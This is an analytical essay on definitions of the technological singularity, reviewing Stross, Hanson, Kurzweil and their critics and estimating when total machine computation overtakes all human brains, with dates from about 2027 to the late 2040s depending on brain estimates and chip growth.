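His first argument is that superintelligent AI is unlikely because human-equivalent AI is unlikely. People want machines that perform human tasks, but not ones that sleep for a third of the day, feel lazy or have motives of their own, so they will probably leave these features out. He wrote that whether anyone wants a machine to be conscious and to have a will is "another question entirely".

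Stross's second argument concerns uploading. He did not consider it obviously impossible, but he suspected that the hardest part would be simulating the body and its interactions with its surroundings. A human mind that still needed a simulated body would be clumsy and out of place in a world made of software. He also expected people's inborn attachment to living things to keep drawing them back to the real world, or to simulations they could not tell from it.

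The third is about the simulation argument, which holds that we may be living in our descendants' simulation of their ancestors. Stross thought that anyone capable of running one would have little interest in ancestors as primitive as us, and that we can't prove anything about it anyway. He concluded that there will be no hard takeoff, no slow takeoff and no "AI-mediated exponential outburst" of any kind. He expected increasingly solicitous machines to shape people's environment instead.

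Hanson replied in the Overcoming Bias post, calling the essay "strong on emotion, but weak on argument". He thought most thoughtful people who expect a singularity would accept much of what Stross had written, including that designers will avoid human failings, that unmodified uploads will eventually be uncompetitive, and that few of our descendants will want to simulate us. In his view, the important questions are when AI will appear, how fast it will improve and how much it will speed up economic growth, and Stross had addressed none of them. Hanson also pointed out that a small fraction of a vast number can still be large. If there are a quadrillion descendants and one in a thousand simulates a single ancestor, there will be a trillion simulated people, more than have ever lived.

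Hanson is more convincing than Stross on the first argument. A machine can surpass people without sharing their need for sleep, and Good's intelligence explosion requires only a machine that is better than people at designing machines. Stross's point about motives is stronger, because a machine with no will of its own would not set out to improve itself, though its owners could tell it to. Similarly, even if an uploaded human mind were clumsy, that would not rule out other kinds of AI.

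All three arguments leave out computing power. A world full of machines that attend to people's needs might require many processors, and together these could compute more than all human brains even if all of Stross's conclusions held. That world would have had its singularity under a crossover definition, but not under the definition in "Troubadour", provided that people could still extrapolate.

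Stross's position was less firm than the essay's conclusion. In a comment quoted by one of Hanson's readers, he wrote that he was "not convinced that the singularity isn't going to happen". He was tired of fans demanding to know exactly when they could upload themselves into "AI heaven".

### A re-implementation of Christianity

By 2025 Stross had become more dismissive. In the LessWrong discussion, he said existing AI was "definitely not actual intelligence-in-a-box" and called the industry a bubble that he was "pretty certain" would burst within a few months. Another participant asked him to restate this as a testable prediction, for example about the share price of the chip maker Nvidia. The bubble had not burst by October 2026. A collapse in chip spending would have delayed a computing crossover without showing whether machines could think.

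His main charge was that belief in the singularity is a religion in disguise. He directed it at what critics call TESCREAL, an acronym for a cluster of movements that includes transhumanism, singularitarianism and rationalism. He argued that self-described rationalists have recreated the patterns of the Christianity they grew up with, minus God and Jesus, and called the result "just a re-implementation of Christianity". Stross, who was raised Jewish, wanted nothing to do with it. He had already given the comparison with religion to Pierre and Boris in "Router", which first appeared in *Asimov's* in 2002.

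The comparison is fair to some believers. People who expect to leave their bodies and live forever in a computer are hoping for something like heaven, and another participant in the discussion remembered "near-messianic believers in the Singularity" in the 2000s. But even if someone expects superhuman machines because they long for salvation, the machines might still arrive. The comparison is also a weak objection to a crossover definition, which involves no salvation and which anyone can test by counting processors, once they agree on an estimate of the brain's computing power.

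One participant asked Stross how to model the future sensibly without the result resembling a religion. He answered that he was something of a sceptic, and described a space opera he had been writing since 2015. Its setting has no singularity, no uploading and no route to superintelligent AI that human-level minds could find. In the story, TESCREAL is a pattern for successful evangelical religions among technological civilisations, and they fight holy wars.

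## Calculating when machine computation overtakes human computation

Kurzweil and Stross's narrator both describe machines overtaking people in computing, and both put the singularity later. A crossover definition removes the delay. In its fullest form, it defines the singularity as the earliest time at which machines can perform more operations per second than all living human brains. In symbols, this is the first time t at which

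M(t) > N(t) × b

where M(t) is the number of operations per second that the world's machines can perform, N(t) is the number of people alive, and b is the brain estimate. The definition needs the word "first" because a war or a collapse in chip production could later push the machines back below the human total.

This definition appears mainly in popular accounts of Kurzweil, which usually state it imprecisely. The blog post *Future Studies can have great relevance to economics* comes close to asserting it, saying that Kurzweil defines his 2045 date by when machines will "significantly exceed the sum total of human brainpower". But it supports this by quoting from the passage in which he denies that the crossover of the early 2030s is the singularity. TechRadar's *When will Singularity happen* defines the singularity as the point where computers become more intelligent than humans, and mentions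 "all human intelligence combined" only when reporting what Kurzweil expects by 2045. Both accounts compare intelligence or brainpower rather than operations per second. None of the writers discussed so far asserts the crossover definition outright, so anyone using it has to supply the details.

### Three comparisons and a formula

Machine and human computation can be compared in three ways. A single-machine crossover, which Moravec tried to date, happens when one computer matches one brain. A flow crossover happens when the machines added in a year provide more computation than the brains added that year. Stross's chapter 2 describes a similar crossover, measured over a day. A stock crossover happens when all machines together exceed all brains together. Only the stock crossover fits the claim that machines have overtaken humanity, so it is the main one to calculate.

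Suppose that the machine stock is M today and multiplies by the same factor g every year. After T years it will be M × g^T. Setting this equal to the human total, N × b, and solving for T gives

T = ln(Nb/M) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If the human total is 100 times the machine stock and the stock triples every year, the crossover is ln(100)/ln(3), or about 4.2 years, away. This is the same calculation as counting doublings, but it uses a yearly growth factor because analysts usually report growth that way.

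The formula treats the number of people as fixed. The world's population is growing by about 0.8% a year, so strictly g should be divided by 1.008. At recent rates of machine growth, this makes the wait about 1% longer, which is far less than the uncertainty from the other inputs.

### How much computing matches a brain

The most thorough study of b is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts for the funder Open Philanthropy and considered four methods.

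The mechanistic method estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce its abilities. Most of the computation in such a model is for signals crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons. A brain has roughly 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, and each carries an average of 0.1 to 1 signals per second. If modelling the effect of one signal takes between 1 and 100 floating-point operations (FLOP), the whole brain needs between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith found this range plausible, and thought the arguments for lower numbers were stronger than those for higher ones.

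The functional method starts from a part of the brain whose work computers can already do and scales up to the whole brain, as Moravec did with the retina. Carlsmith gave this method less weight, partly because the retina differs from the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. Estimates based on some recent artificial neural network models of retinal neurons exceed his range, but he considered them weak evidence.

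The limit method uses physics to set an upper limit on the computation needed to match the brain. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at body temperature. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10²¹ bits per second. If every operation in an equivalent computer program corresponds to at least one erased bit in the brain, the program needs no more than that many operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider the method conclusive, because that assumption is open to doubt, but he thought it unlikely that the program would need more.

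The fourth method uses the rate at which parts of the brain communicate. Carlsmith discussed it only briefly, hoping that others would develop it.

He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would more likely than not be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software, and he put the chance that more than 10²¹ is required at less than 10%. Moravec's 10¹⁴ and Kurzweil's 10¹⁶ both fall within his mechanistic range. But he warned that the numbers are rough, that neuroscientists have reached no consensus, and that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have leaned towards low estimates.

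Like Moravec's, his figure is an amount of computing that would be enough to do the brain's work, and a more efficient program might need less. It is enough only if the computer also has enough memory and can move data quickly enough to keep its processors busy, which is often the harder problem in practice. With this b, the stock crossover is when the world's computers have enough raw processing speed to do the work of every human brain, whether or not they have the memory, data connections and software they would also need.

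Estimates are much higher for copying a brain than for matching its abilities. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates the computing power needed to emulate a brain in real time at different levels of detail. A network of simplified neurons that send spikes to one another would take about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. Modelling the electrical behaviour of each neuron's separate compartments would take about 10²², adding the chemistry of metabolism about 10²⁵, and following individual molecules about 10⁴³. Nobody knows how much of this detail matters to thought. If most of it does not, a crossover calculation based on the finer levels would include a lot of computation that contributes nothing to thought.

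### The world's machine stock

In the best-known historical estimate of machine computation, Martin Hilbert and Priscila López (2011) found that the world's general-purpose computers could carry out 6.4 × 10¹⁸ instructions per second in 2007, and that this capacity had grown by 58% a year since 1986. López and Hilbert's *Methodological and Statistical Background on The World's Technological Capacity* (2012) explains that these figures measure the maximum installed capacity, not how much of it people used. An extract from their 2011 paper, published in Mother Jones (2011), describes the total as roughly comparable to the number of nerve impulses in one human brain, which they put at a maximum of 10¹⁷ per second.

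If one instruction counts as one operation and a brain performs 10¹⁵ operations per second, Carlsmith's middle figure, the world's computers in 2007 were equal to 6,400 brains. There were about 6.7 billion people, so human computation was about a million times greater. If machine computation grew 58% a year, it would catch up around 2037.

Since then, chips designed for AI have become a large part of the total. The research group Epoch AI estimates how many of these chips companies have sold, and expresses their combined computing capacity in H100-equivalents, or H100e. One H100e is the computing speed of one H100, the Nvidia chip that was the most widely used for AI in 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* (2026) puts the world's AI computing capacity at 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026.

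The formula uses operations per second, so this figure has to be converted. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) assumes that Huawei's 910C chip performs about 1,550 trillion operations per second, and counts each 910C as about 0.77 H100e in its totals. One H100e is therefore about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. At that rate, the stock at the end of March could perform about 4 × 10²² operations per second, equal to 40 million brains at the middle estimate.

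This number depends on several choices about what to count:

- **Devices.** Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out smaller makers, as well as phones, personal computers and ordinary servers. If general-purpose computers had kept growing by 58% a year since 2007, they would now have nearly as much capacity as the AI chips.
- **Peak or actual use.** The figures give each chip's maximum speed on paper. Real programs run more slowly, and some chips stand idle.
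- **Precision.** The operations are on 8-bit numbers, which can take only 256 different values. Chips usually perform about half as many operations per second on 16-bit numbers.
- **Installation.** Chips take time to come online. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, but that only 12 to 16 million were operating.

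These choices have a fairly small effect on the crossover date. At recent growth rates, counting 16-bit operations would delay the crossover by about nine months, and including general-purpose computers on the generous assumption above would bring it forward by nearly as much. If chips averaged only a quarter of their peak speed, the crossover in actual use would come about a year and a half after the crossover in capacity. Epoch does not subtract retired chips, but argues that this has little effect while the stock is growing so quickly, because most of the capacity is new.

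### How fast the stock is growing

Estimates of g have fallen. In early 2026, Epoch AI reported that total capacity had grown by a factor of about 3.3 a year since 2022. Capacity tripled in 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that it had grown by a factor of 2.6 over the latest year.

Sales show the same slowdown. According to Epoch AI, the capacity that companies add each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, but has grown by about 2.5 times a year since 2024. This growth may be slowing further, but the signs are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. If additions keep growing by 2.5 times a year, the total stock will eventually grow at the same rate, so 2.6 is a reasonable current value for g.

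The growth rate also depends on the measure. Epoch found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew by 4.6 times over the year in which computing capacity grew by 2.6 times. Measuring machines by the agent work they can do would therefore show them gaining much faster than counting 8-bit operations would, but it would require a comparable measure for people.

### The date range

With 8.3 billion people, a machine stock of 4 × 10²² operations per second at the end of March 2026 and growth of 2.6 times a year, the formula gives these dates for the stock crossover:

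| Brain estimate (operations per second) | All human brains | Human total divided by machine stock | Wait from March 2026 | Stock crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10¹³ | 8.3 × 10²² | 2.1 | 0.8 years | Around the start of 2027 |
| Middle: 10¹⁵ | 8.3 × 10²⁴ | 205 | 5.6 years | 2031 |
| High: 10¹⁷ | 8.3 × 10²⁶ | 20,500 | 10.4 years | 2036 |
| Carlsmith's outer figure: 10²¹ | 8.3 × 10³⁰ | 205 million | 20 years | 2046 |

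The first three rows span the range that Carlsmith found plausible, so the dates at current growth run from roughly 2027 to 2036. This is not a confidence interval, because Carlsmith did not give a probability that the right figure lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷, and the table assumes steady growth for up to twenty years.

Under the low estimate of human computation, the crossover is so close that whether it has already happened depends on how operations are counted. If machine computation had kept growing at its 2025 rate of threefold a year, it would have passed the low estimate in late November 2026. Counting 16-bit operations instead would put the date in the second half of 2027.

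On most estimates, the single-machine crossover has already happened. One H100, which Nvidia first shipped in the third quarter of 2022, exceeds the middle figure of 10¹⁵. Larger machines passed higher estimates earlier. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at about 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, above the top of his plausible range. The largest AI data centre that Epoch AI tracks is Colossus 2 in Memphis, with 1.475 million H100 equivalents, or about 3 × 10²¹ operations per second. If a whole data centre counts as one machine, Colossus 2 exceeds Carlsmith's outer figure but falls short of Sandberg and Bostrom's 10²² for emulating the electrical behaviour of neurons.

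Comparing yearly additions gives a date in between. The population grows by about 69 million people a year, which at the middle estimate adds 6.9 × 10²² operations per second. The stock of AI chips tripled to about 20 million H100e in 2025, so companies added about 13 million, or 2.7 × 10²² operations per second, about 40% of the human additions. If machine additions grow by 2.5 times a year, they would almost equal human additions in 2026 and clearly exceed them in 2027. At the low estimate, machine additions overtook human additions in 2023, and at the high estimate they would do so around 2031.

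Counting births rather than net population growth would nearly double the human side and delay this crossover by about eight months. Kurzweil compares yearly machine production with the total stock of human brains. If the machine stock grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, his comparison would give a date about six months after the stock crossover.

At the middle estimate, one chip overtook one brain in 2022, the machine computation added each year overtakes the human computation added each year around the end of 2026, and total machine computation overtakes total human computation in 2031. The choice of comparison alone changes the date by nine years.

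### Why disagreements about the brain move the date so little

A 10,000-fold disagreement about the brain sounds as if it should make the calculation useless. But the brain estimate appears inside a logarithm. If one person's value of b is k times another's, their dates for the stock crossover differ by

ln(k) / ln(g)

years, whatever the population and the current machine stock. For a 10,000-fold difference, this is 8.4 years if the stock triples every year, 9.6 years if it grows by 2.6 times, and 13.3 years if it doubles. Each extra factor of ten in the brain estimate takes only a little over two years of threefold growth to make up.

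Very high estimates of the brain's computation therefore give dates that many readers would live to see. If machine computation grows 2.6 times a year, Sandberg and Bostrom's network of spiking neurons gives a crossover in 2039, and their model of electrical behaviour gives 2048. Even the brain estimate implied by *Accelerando*, twenty billion times Moravec's, gives 2054.

Errors in the machine stock shrink in the same way. Epoch's 90% intervals typically run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to one and a half times it, which moves the date by about five months in either direction. An error in g has a larger effect the longer the wait. If g is 2 rather than 2.6, every wait becomes 38% longer, which adds about three months in the low case and nearly four years in the high one.

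Taking the logarithm narrows the range of dates but does not reduce the uncertainty about the brain. If current growth continues, in 2030 people who accept the low estimate would say that the crossover happened about three years earlier, while people who accept the high estimate would say that it was more than six years away. To agree on a date, they would need to agree about neuroscience and about how much of the brain's detail a computer has to reproduce, because more accurate counts of chips would not resolve their disagreement.

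### If growth slows

Growth of 2.6 times a year is hard to sustain. In its May 2026 article, Epoch estimated that spending on AI chips and data centres would approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of gross world product. The largest cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and the amount of computing a given sum buys has been growing by about 30% a year. If total spending grew by 70% a year for another five years, it would reach about 14% of today's gross world product. Even then, higher spending and better prices together would multiply yearly additions of computing by only about 2.2 each year, somewhat less than the recent rate.

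Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reported in June that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Investment could still continue, since companies can borrow or sell shares, and Epoch's August case study of Anthropic suggested that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

Electricity may be a tighter limit. When the stock was about 15 million H100e, the chips alone would have drawn over 10 gigawatts at full power, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. That is about 670 watts per H100e. Matching the middle estimate of total human computation would take about 4.2 billion H100e, which would draw 2.8 terawatts at the same efficiency. Cooling and other equipment roughly double a data centre's power needs, bringing the total to about 5.5 terawatts.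 All the world's power stations generate about 3.5 terawatts on average.

Chips are becoming more efficient, however. OpenAI's data-centre power tripled in both 2024 and 2025 while its computing capacity roughly quadrupled each year, so its computing per watt rose by about a third a year. If the whole industry improved at that rate until 2031, the machines would need about 1.1 terawatts at the middle crossover. That is still nearly a third of the world's current electricity generation, and companies would have to build most of the supply in five years.

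If the high brain estimate is correct, machines would need about 28 terawatts to match total human computation in 2036, even with the same steady gains in efficiency. That is eight times current world electricity generation. Either efficiency must improve much faster or the computing stock must grow more slowly, so the crossover will probably come well after 2036.

The next table shows the recalculated date for several kinds of slower growth, with threefold growth for comparison. A growth factor of 1.58 is the rate Hilbert and López found for general-purpose computers before 2007.

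| Growth of the machine stock | Low brain estimate | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times a year, as in 2025 | 2026 | 2031 | 2035 |
| 2.6 times a year | Around the start of 2027 | 2031 | 2036 |
| 2 times a year | 2027 | 2033 | 2040 |
| 2.6 times a year until the end of 2028, then 1.58 | Around the start of 2027 | 2034 | 2044 |
| 1.58 times a year from now on | 2027 | 2037 | 2047 |
| Flat spending, with chips 30% better value each year | 2027 | 2042 | 2060 |

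The formula does not apply directly to the last row, because the stock no longer grows by a constant factor. With flat spending, the capacity that companies add each year rises by 30%. The stock grows by about 80% in the first year, because the additions are large compared with the existing stock, but its growth soon slows towards 30% a year. The dates in this row also depend on the assumption that every chip stays in service. If chips lasted only six years, the middle and high dates would be nearly a year later, because older chips make up a larger share of a slowly growing stock.

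Slower growth hardly changes the date in the low case, where the stock of machine computation only has to little more than double. It delays the high case most, because the stock there must grow more than 20,000-fold. Cutting growth from 2.6 to 1.58 times a year widens the date range from about ten years to twenty, and flat spending widens it to more than thirty. Estimates of the brain's computation differ by the same 10,000-fold in every row, but that difference spans more years when machine computation grows more slowly.

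Slower growth also changes the power estimate. At a growth rate of 1.58 times a year, the crossover in the high case would not come until 2047. If efficiency improved by a third every year until then, the machines would need about 1.1 terawatts, the same as in the middle case in 2031. Two decades of such improvement are far from certain, but the high brain estimate is easier to reconcile with a crossover in the 2040s than with one in 2036. A date range that takes electricity into account therefore runs from about 2027 into the late 2040s.

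## Objections to defining the singularity by computing power, and the replies

A crossover definition puts the singularity between about 2027 and the late 2040s, while few rival definitions give any date without relying on a theory of intelligence. Someone who chooses an estimate of the brain's computing power and a rule for counting chips can calculate a crossover date, check the forecast against chip sales every quarter, and acknowledge that it was wrong if machines are still behind after that date. The calculation doesn't require deciding whether a language model understands what it writes, or whether intelligence is one ability or many.

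Kurzweil's own definition is much harder to apply than a comparison of computing power. He defines the singularity as a period when technological change is so rapid and deep that it transforms human life irreversibly. *Review of Kurzweil, ‘The Singularity is Near’* finds this vaguer than the older usage, in which the word meant the arrival of machine superintelligence. Two historians could agree about everything that happened in the 2040s and still disagree about whether the change was deep enough. They would have much less room to disagree about whether machine computation had overtaken human computation, once they had agreed how to measure both.

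However, evidence can refute only the forecast, not the stipulation behind it. To explain why anyone should care about the crossover, a defender needs an argument, and the natural one has four premises:

1. Human brains compute at some rate, so all living brains together have a total.
2. The total for machines will exceed the total for brains.
3. More computation brings greater intelligence, so machines will then be more intelligent than people.
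4. Greater-than-human intelligence will transform the world.

If all four premises are true, the crossover brings a transformation, and "singularity" is a fair name for it. The first, third and fourth premises need more support than the second, which requires only that chip production keep growing for some years, or for a few decades if growth slows.

### What to count in a brain

A brain's rate of computation depends on what an observer decides to count, because a brain does not execute instructions. One option is to count sums. If a person with a pencil does one sum every ten seconds, the 4.1 billion people alive in 1976 could together do about 410 million a second. The Cray-1, a supercomputer of that year, could do up to 160 million a second, so three of them could do more sums than all of humanity. By this measure, machines overtook humans about half a century ago, but nobody observed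 a singularity.

Human computation can also be estimated from behaviour. Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024), estimated how much information people express through their actions. A typist who writes 120 words a minute makes about ten keystrokes a second. English is so predictable that each keystroke carries only about one bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Their estimates for other skilled tasks were similar. At that rate, the world's 8.3 billion people would produce 83 billion bits a second. To match that in text, each of the world's 20 million H100-equivalents would have to write about 4,000 characters a second. A chip running a small language model for many users at once can write roughly that much, so machines may already match humans by this measure.

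| What to count | One person | All people | Machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums done by hand | 0.1 a second | 8.3 × 10⁸ a second | Ahead since the 1970s |
| Information in behaviour | 10 bits a second | 8.3 × 10¹⁰ bits a second | Perhaps level now |
| Operations that would do the brain's work (middle estimate) | 10¹⁵ a second | 8.3 × 10²⁴ a second | Ahead in 2031 at current growth |
| Electrical or metabolic power | 20 watts | 166 gigawatts | AI chips draw about 13 gigawatts at full power |

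A defender of the definition will want to rule out most of these rows. Sums and keystrokes capture very little of what a brain does, and under the last row, oddly, more efficient chips would postpone the crossover. The brain estimate remains, but Carlsmith's figure is the computing power that would be enough to perform tasks as well as a brain, given the right software. To know that figure, a researcher has to know which tasks matter and how efficiently software could perform them. The brain estimate is therefore open to the same disputes about intelligence that the definition was supposed to avoid.

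Choosing whichever measure crosses over when the upheaval begins would be circular, because the crossover would mark the singularity only by the defender's choice. A defender can avoid this by counting physical events that can be identified without a theory of intelligence, such as the 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals that cross a brain's synapses each second. But chips have no synapses, so the comparison also needs a conversion rate between synaptic signals and arithmetic operations, and neuroscience does not provide a unique one. The defender can fix a rate in advance and explain the choice, which would make the date definite but partly a matter of convention.

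### Idle chips, video and ants

Even with an agreed unit, a total can include computation that has nothing to do with thought. If the definition compares capacity, an unused chip counts as much as one that is proving theorems, and a government could bring about the singularity by stockpiling chips. Counting only the chips in operation avoids this problem. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of how many chips are running, it would delay the crossover by only three to six months at current growth.

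Even chips in operation may be doing something trivial. If companies used every new chip to sharpen video streams, machines would overtake humanity in operations per second without writing a sentence or planning anything. A defender can reply that people also use much of their brainpower for vision, so the human total already includes a great deal of visual processing. This is a fair answer to the complaint that the comparison favours machines, but it does not explain why a large amount of video processing should count as a singularity, since the streaming chips do not guide a mind as human vision does.

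Animals pose a similar problem. Schultheiss and colleagues estimated in 2022 that about 20 quadrillion ants are alive at any time. If an ant has about 250,000 neurons, ants have 5 × 10²¹ in total, about seven times as many as all human beings. An ant's neuron may do less computation than a person's, and if it does less than a seventh as much, humans still compute more in total. But around 10,000 BCE, when perhaps five million people were alive, ants as numerous as today's would have had more than ten thousand times as many neurons as humanity. People still went on to remake the planet, so their power to do so did not come from having a larger share of the world's neural computation.

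One reply is that ants cannot pool their neurons, whereas engineers can connect thousands of chips and train a single system on them. This does make machines more serious rivals to humans than ants are. But it also means that the important quantity is how much computation works on the same problem, and how well, rather than the total.

Pooling human and machine computation also has limits. In *The Singularity is Further Than it Appears*, Naam describes companies as having much greater than human intelligence and already working to increase it. His favourite example is Intel, which uses tens of thousands of human brains and probably millions of processor cores to design better processors, and which has not "achieved transcendence". Someone who expects an intelligence explosion can reply that a new processor speeds up Intel's design software but leaves its engineers thinking at the same speed.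 The feedback would be stronger if the engineers were programs too. This reply depends on whether people or programs do the designing, and makes no use of the company's combined total of brain and machine computation.

### Hardware without the software

Critics of Kurzweil have focused on the step from computation to intelligence. The computer scientist Drew McDermott published *Kurzweil's argument for the success of AI* (2006) a year after Kurzweil's book. Proulx (2007), drawing on a reply by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, lists McDermott's main criticisms: that Kurzweil had not proved a singularity was coming, that scanning a brain into a computer would not make human intelligence understandable, and that machines could not realistically increase their capacities without limit.

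The criticism about scanning identifies a real gap. With a good enough scan, a fast enough computer might run a copy of a brain, and the copy might think. That would add one more human mind, but its owners might understand it no better than they understand other people's minds, and they would have no method for making a more intelligent one.

Goertzel (2007), in *Human-level artificial general intelligence and the possibility of a technological singularity*, judged McDermott's arguments inadequate and thought Kurzweil had described one plausible scenario very well. But he did not think AI had to come from copying brains. According to Proulx, Goertzel's alternative was to let AI systems learn in online virtual worlds, for example as talking parrots that would pick up language from thousands of human players.

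Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves put the case about software more fully in *The Singularity Isn't Near*, a 2011 article in MIT Technology Review. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near* reconstructs their argument that human-level AI requires software as well as hardware, and that there are three ways to get the software: understand the brain in scientific detail, duplicate brains, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves did not expect human-level AI by 2045. Science would have to accelerate massively to understand the brain by then, but they expected a "complexity brake" to slow it, because each advance reveals how much more there is to explain.

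They compared the problem with simulating a bird's flight, an analogy that Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* quotes. A programmer with a complete diagram of the bird's anatomy would still need to know how the parts work together. A brain scan is like that diagram. In their view, faster hardware only runs existing programs faster, without supplying the missing knowledge.

Kurzweil (2011), in *Kurzweil responds*, complained that Allen appeared not to have read his book, since the article cited only an essay from 2001. He had already given a more substantial answer in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (Kurzweil, 2006), where he argued that the design of the brain must be about a billion times simpler than the brain itself, because the genome, which contains the design, compresses to between 30 and 100 million bytes. But his deadline for modelling all the brain's regions, the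 mid-2020s, has passed, and neuroscientists still don't have those models. The genome argument also leaves out what a brain learns after birth.

Neither side foresaw how much AI would improve without a scientific understanding of the brain. Most recent progress has come from artificial neural networks, programs with a very large number of adjustable values. Instead of writing the program's skills, developers give it examples, and a training procedure adjusts the values step by step to reduce its errors. The errors fall in a fairly regular way as developers use more computing power, more examples and larger networks. Goertzel was right that machines could learn language from many human teachers, though language models learned from text people had already written rather than from people playing with parrots.

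The best reply to Allen and Greaves is that extra hardware has in effect produced better software. The AI contributions to mathematics and biology that Clark cited in October 2026 came after years of scaling up hardware. Allen and Greaves are still right that human-level AI requires software, but their doubt about building it from scratch looks much weaker than it did in 2011.

Scaling gives limited support to a crossover definition, because it concerns the computing that goes into one system. Training a network with ten times as much computing will probably produce a better network, but training ten networks of the original size adds as much computing to the world's total without making any of them better than before. In Epoch AI's figures, the world's capacity to run AI agents has also recently grown faster than its computing capacity, so something other than extra computing must account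 for the difference.

### Diminishing returns

Even if more computation brings more intelligence, the gain may be small relative to the increase in computation. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) measured the effect of computing power on chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and the search for underground oil. Computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement in these fields, but it had to grow exponentially to produce linear gains. Each tenfold increase added roughly the same amount to performance. These results are evidence for something like Vinge's half-serious counterpoint to Moore's law, which had the same form.

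On a logarithmic curve like this, nothing unusual happens at the crossover. As machine computing goes from half the human total to twice that total, it grows fourfold. This produces about 60% of the gain from a tenfold increase, the same as every earlier fourfold increase did.

A linear gain may be larger than it sounds, however. On the Elo scale used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred times as much. Equal steps in rating therefore multiply the odds of winning, so the same progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. This reply applies to contests between players but not to weather forecasts, where reducing the error by half a degree has no such multiplying effect.

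In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher Thorstad (2024) used these results to argue against a stronger claim, that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. According to Harris's summary of the paper for the Effective Altruism Forum, the best circuits had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. If intelligence had grown in proportion, computers would have become 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad takes it as obvious that they did not, and he is surely right that nothing so dramatic happened. But intelligence has no agreed unit, so it is hard to say what a 33-millionfold increase would have looked like.

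Thorstad expected critics to object to the measures. According to another *Summary* of his paper, he replied that defenders of the singularity hypothesis had not offered any alternative measure that improves exponentially and consistently. Epoch's figure for agents is a possible candidate, but it covers only one year and measures how much work the world's machines can do rather than how intelligent any one agent is.

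Thorstad also argues that progress becomes more expensive. Between 1971 and 2014, the semiconductor industry kept Moore's law going only by spending far more on research, and by one leading estimate the productivity of that research fell eighteenfold. He rejects Chalmers's example of Turing because it supports the proportionality thesis at only one point on the intelligence scale. Turing may not be a good example even at that point, since some of his contemporaries were probably more intelligent and did not design the first computer.

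Some readers of Harris's summary objected that standard economic models can produce ever faster growth even when ideas keep getting harder to find. This happens if AI can replace workers at most tasks and the extra output pays for more AI. Thorstad replied that he had never called diminishing returns decisive. He considers them a reason to doubt the hypothesis until someone gives a strong argument for it, and he finds the main arguments so far weak.

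Even Yampolskiy (2017), who wrote *The Singularity May Be Near* in reply to Walsh's scepticism, accepts that self-improving software would soon use up the easy improvements and that later ones would be rarer and smaller. Walsh adds that the problems may get harder faster than the systems improve, as some people think has happened in theoretical physics. Naam concludes that a takeoff will not happen unless the difficulty of creating intelligence grows linearly or almost linearly with its level.

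*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the answer depends on how quickly returns diminish and on how long each round of improvement takes. Suppose that round n takes a time Tₙ and adds an amount ΔAₙ to the system's ability A. Then A goes to infinity at a finite date if and only if

the sum of all the Tₙ is finite, and the sum of all the ΔAₙ is infinite.

In Walsh's example, each gain is half the last, so the gains have a finite sum and there is no singularity, however fast the rounds become. But suppose the gains shrink as 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ and so on, and the rounds shorten slightly faster, with the nth round's length proportional to 1/n^1.01. If the first round takes a year, all the rounds together take about 101 years, and the gains over that time add up to infinity. This is a singularity in the mathematical sense, despite diminishing returns. If every round takes the same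 time, no pattern of finite gains can produce one.

Neither condition depends on humanity's total computing power. More hardware can shorten the rounds or enlarge the gains, but the sums behave the same way whether machines have a tenth of that total or ten times as much.

### Superhuman minds before the crossover

The last premise, that greater-than-human intelligence will transform the world, is plausible but far from certain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites a survey that asked AI researchers how likely explosive growth would be within two years of machines reaching a high level of intelligence. The median answer was 20%. Many of the researchers may expect a slower transformation, but they generally did not expect explosive growth to follow so quickly.

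Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of Wired magazine, doubts that a greater intelligence can necessarily produce one greater still. In The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near*, he points out that a chimpanzee is hundreds of times smarter than an ant but still cannot make a mind smarter than its own. People only assume that they themselves can. Kurzweil replied that chimpanzees fall just short of the threshold because they cannot create technology. Their brains are smaller, and their thumbs do not pivot in a way that allows fine work. Humans have crossed it, and he thinks they have already shown that they can model parts of their own brains. Such models are evidence that people can copy some of what a brain does, but improving on a whole mind would be a larger step.

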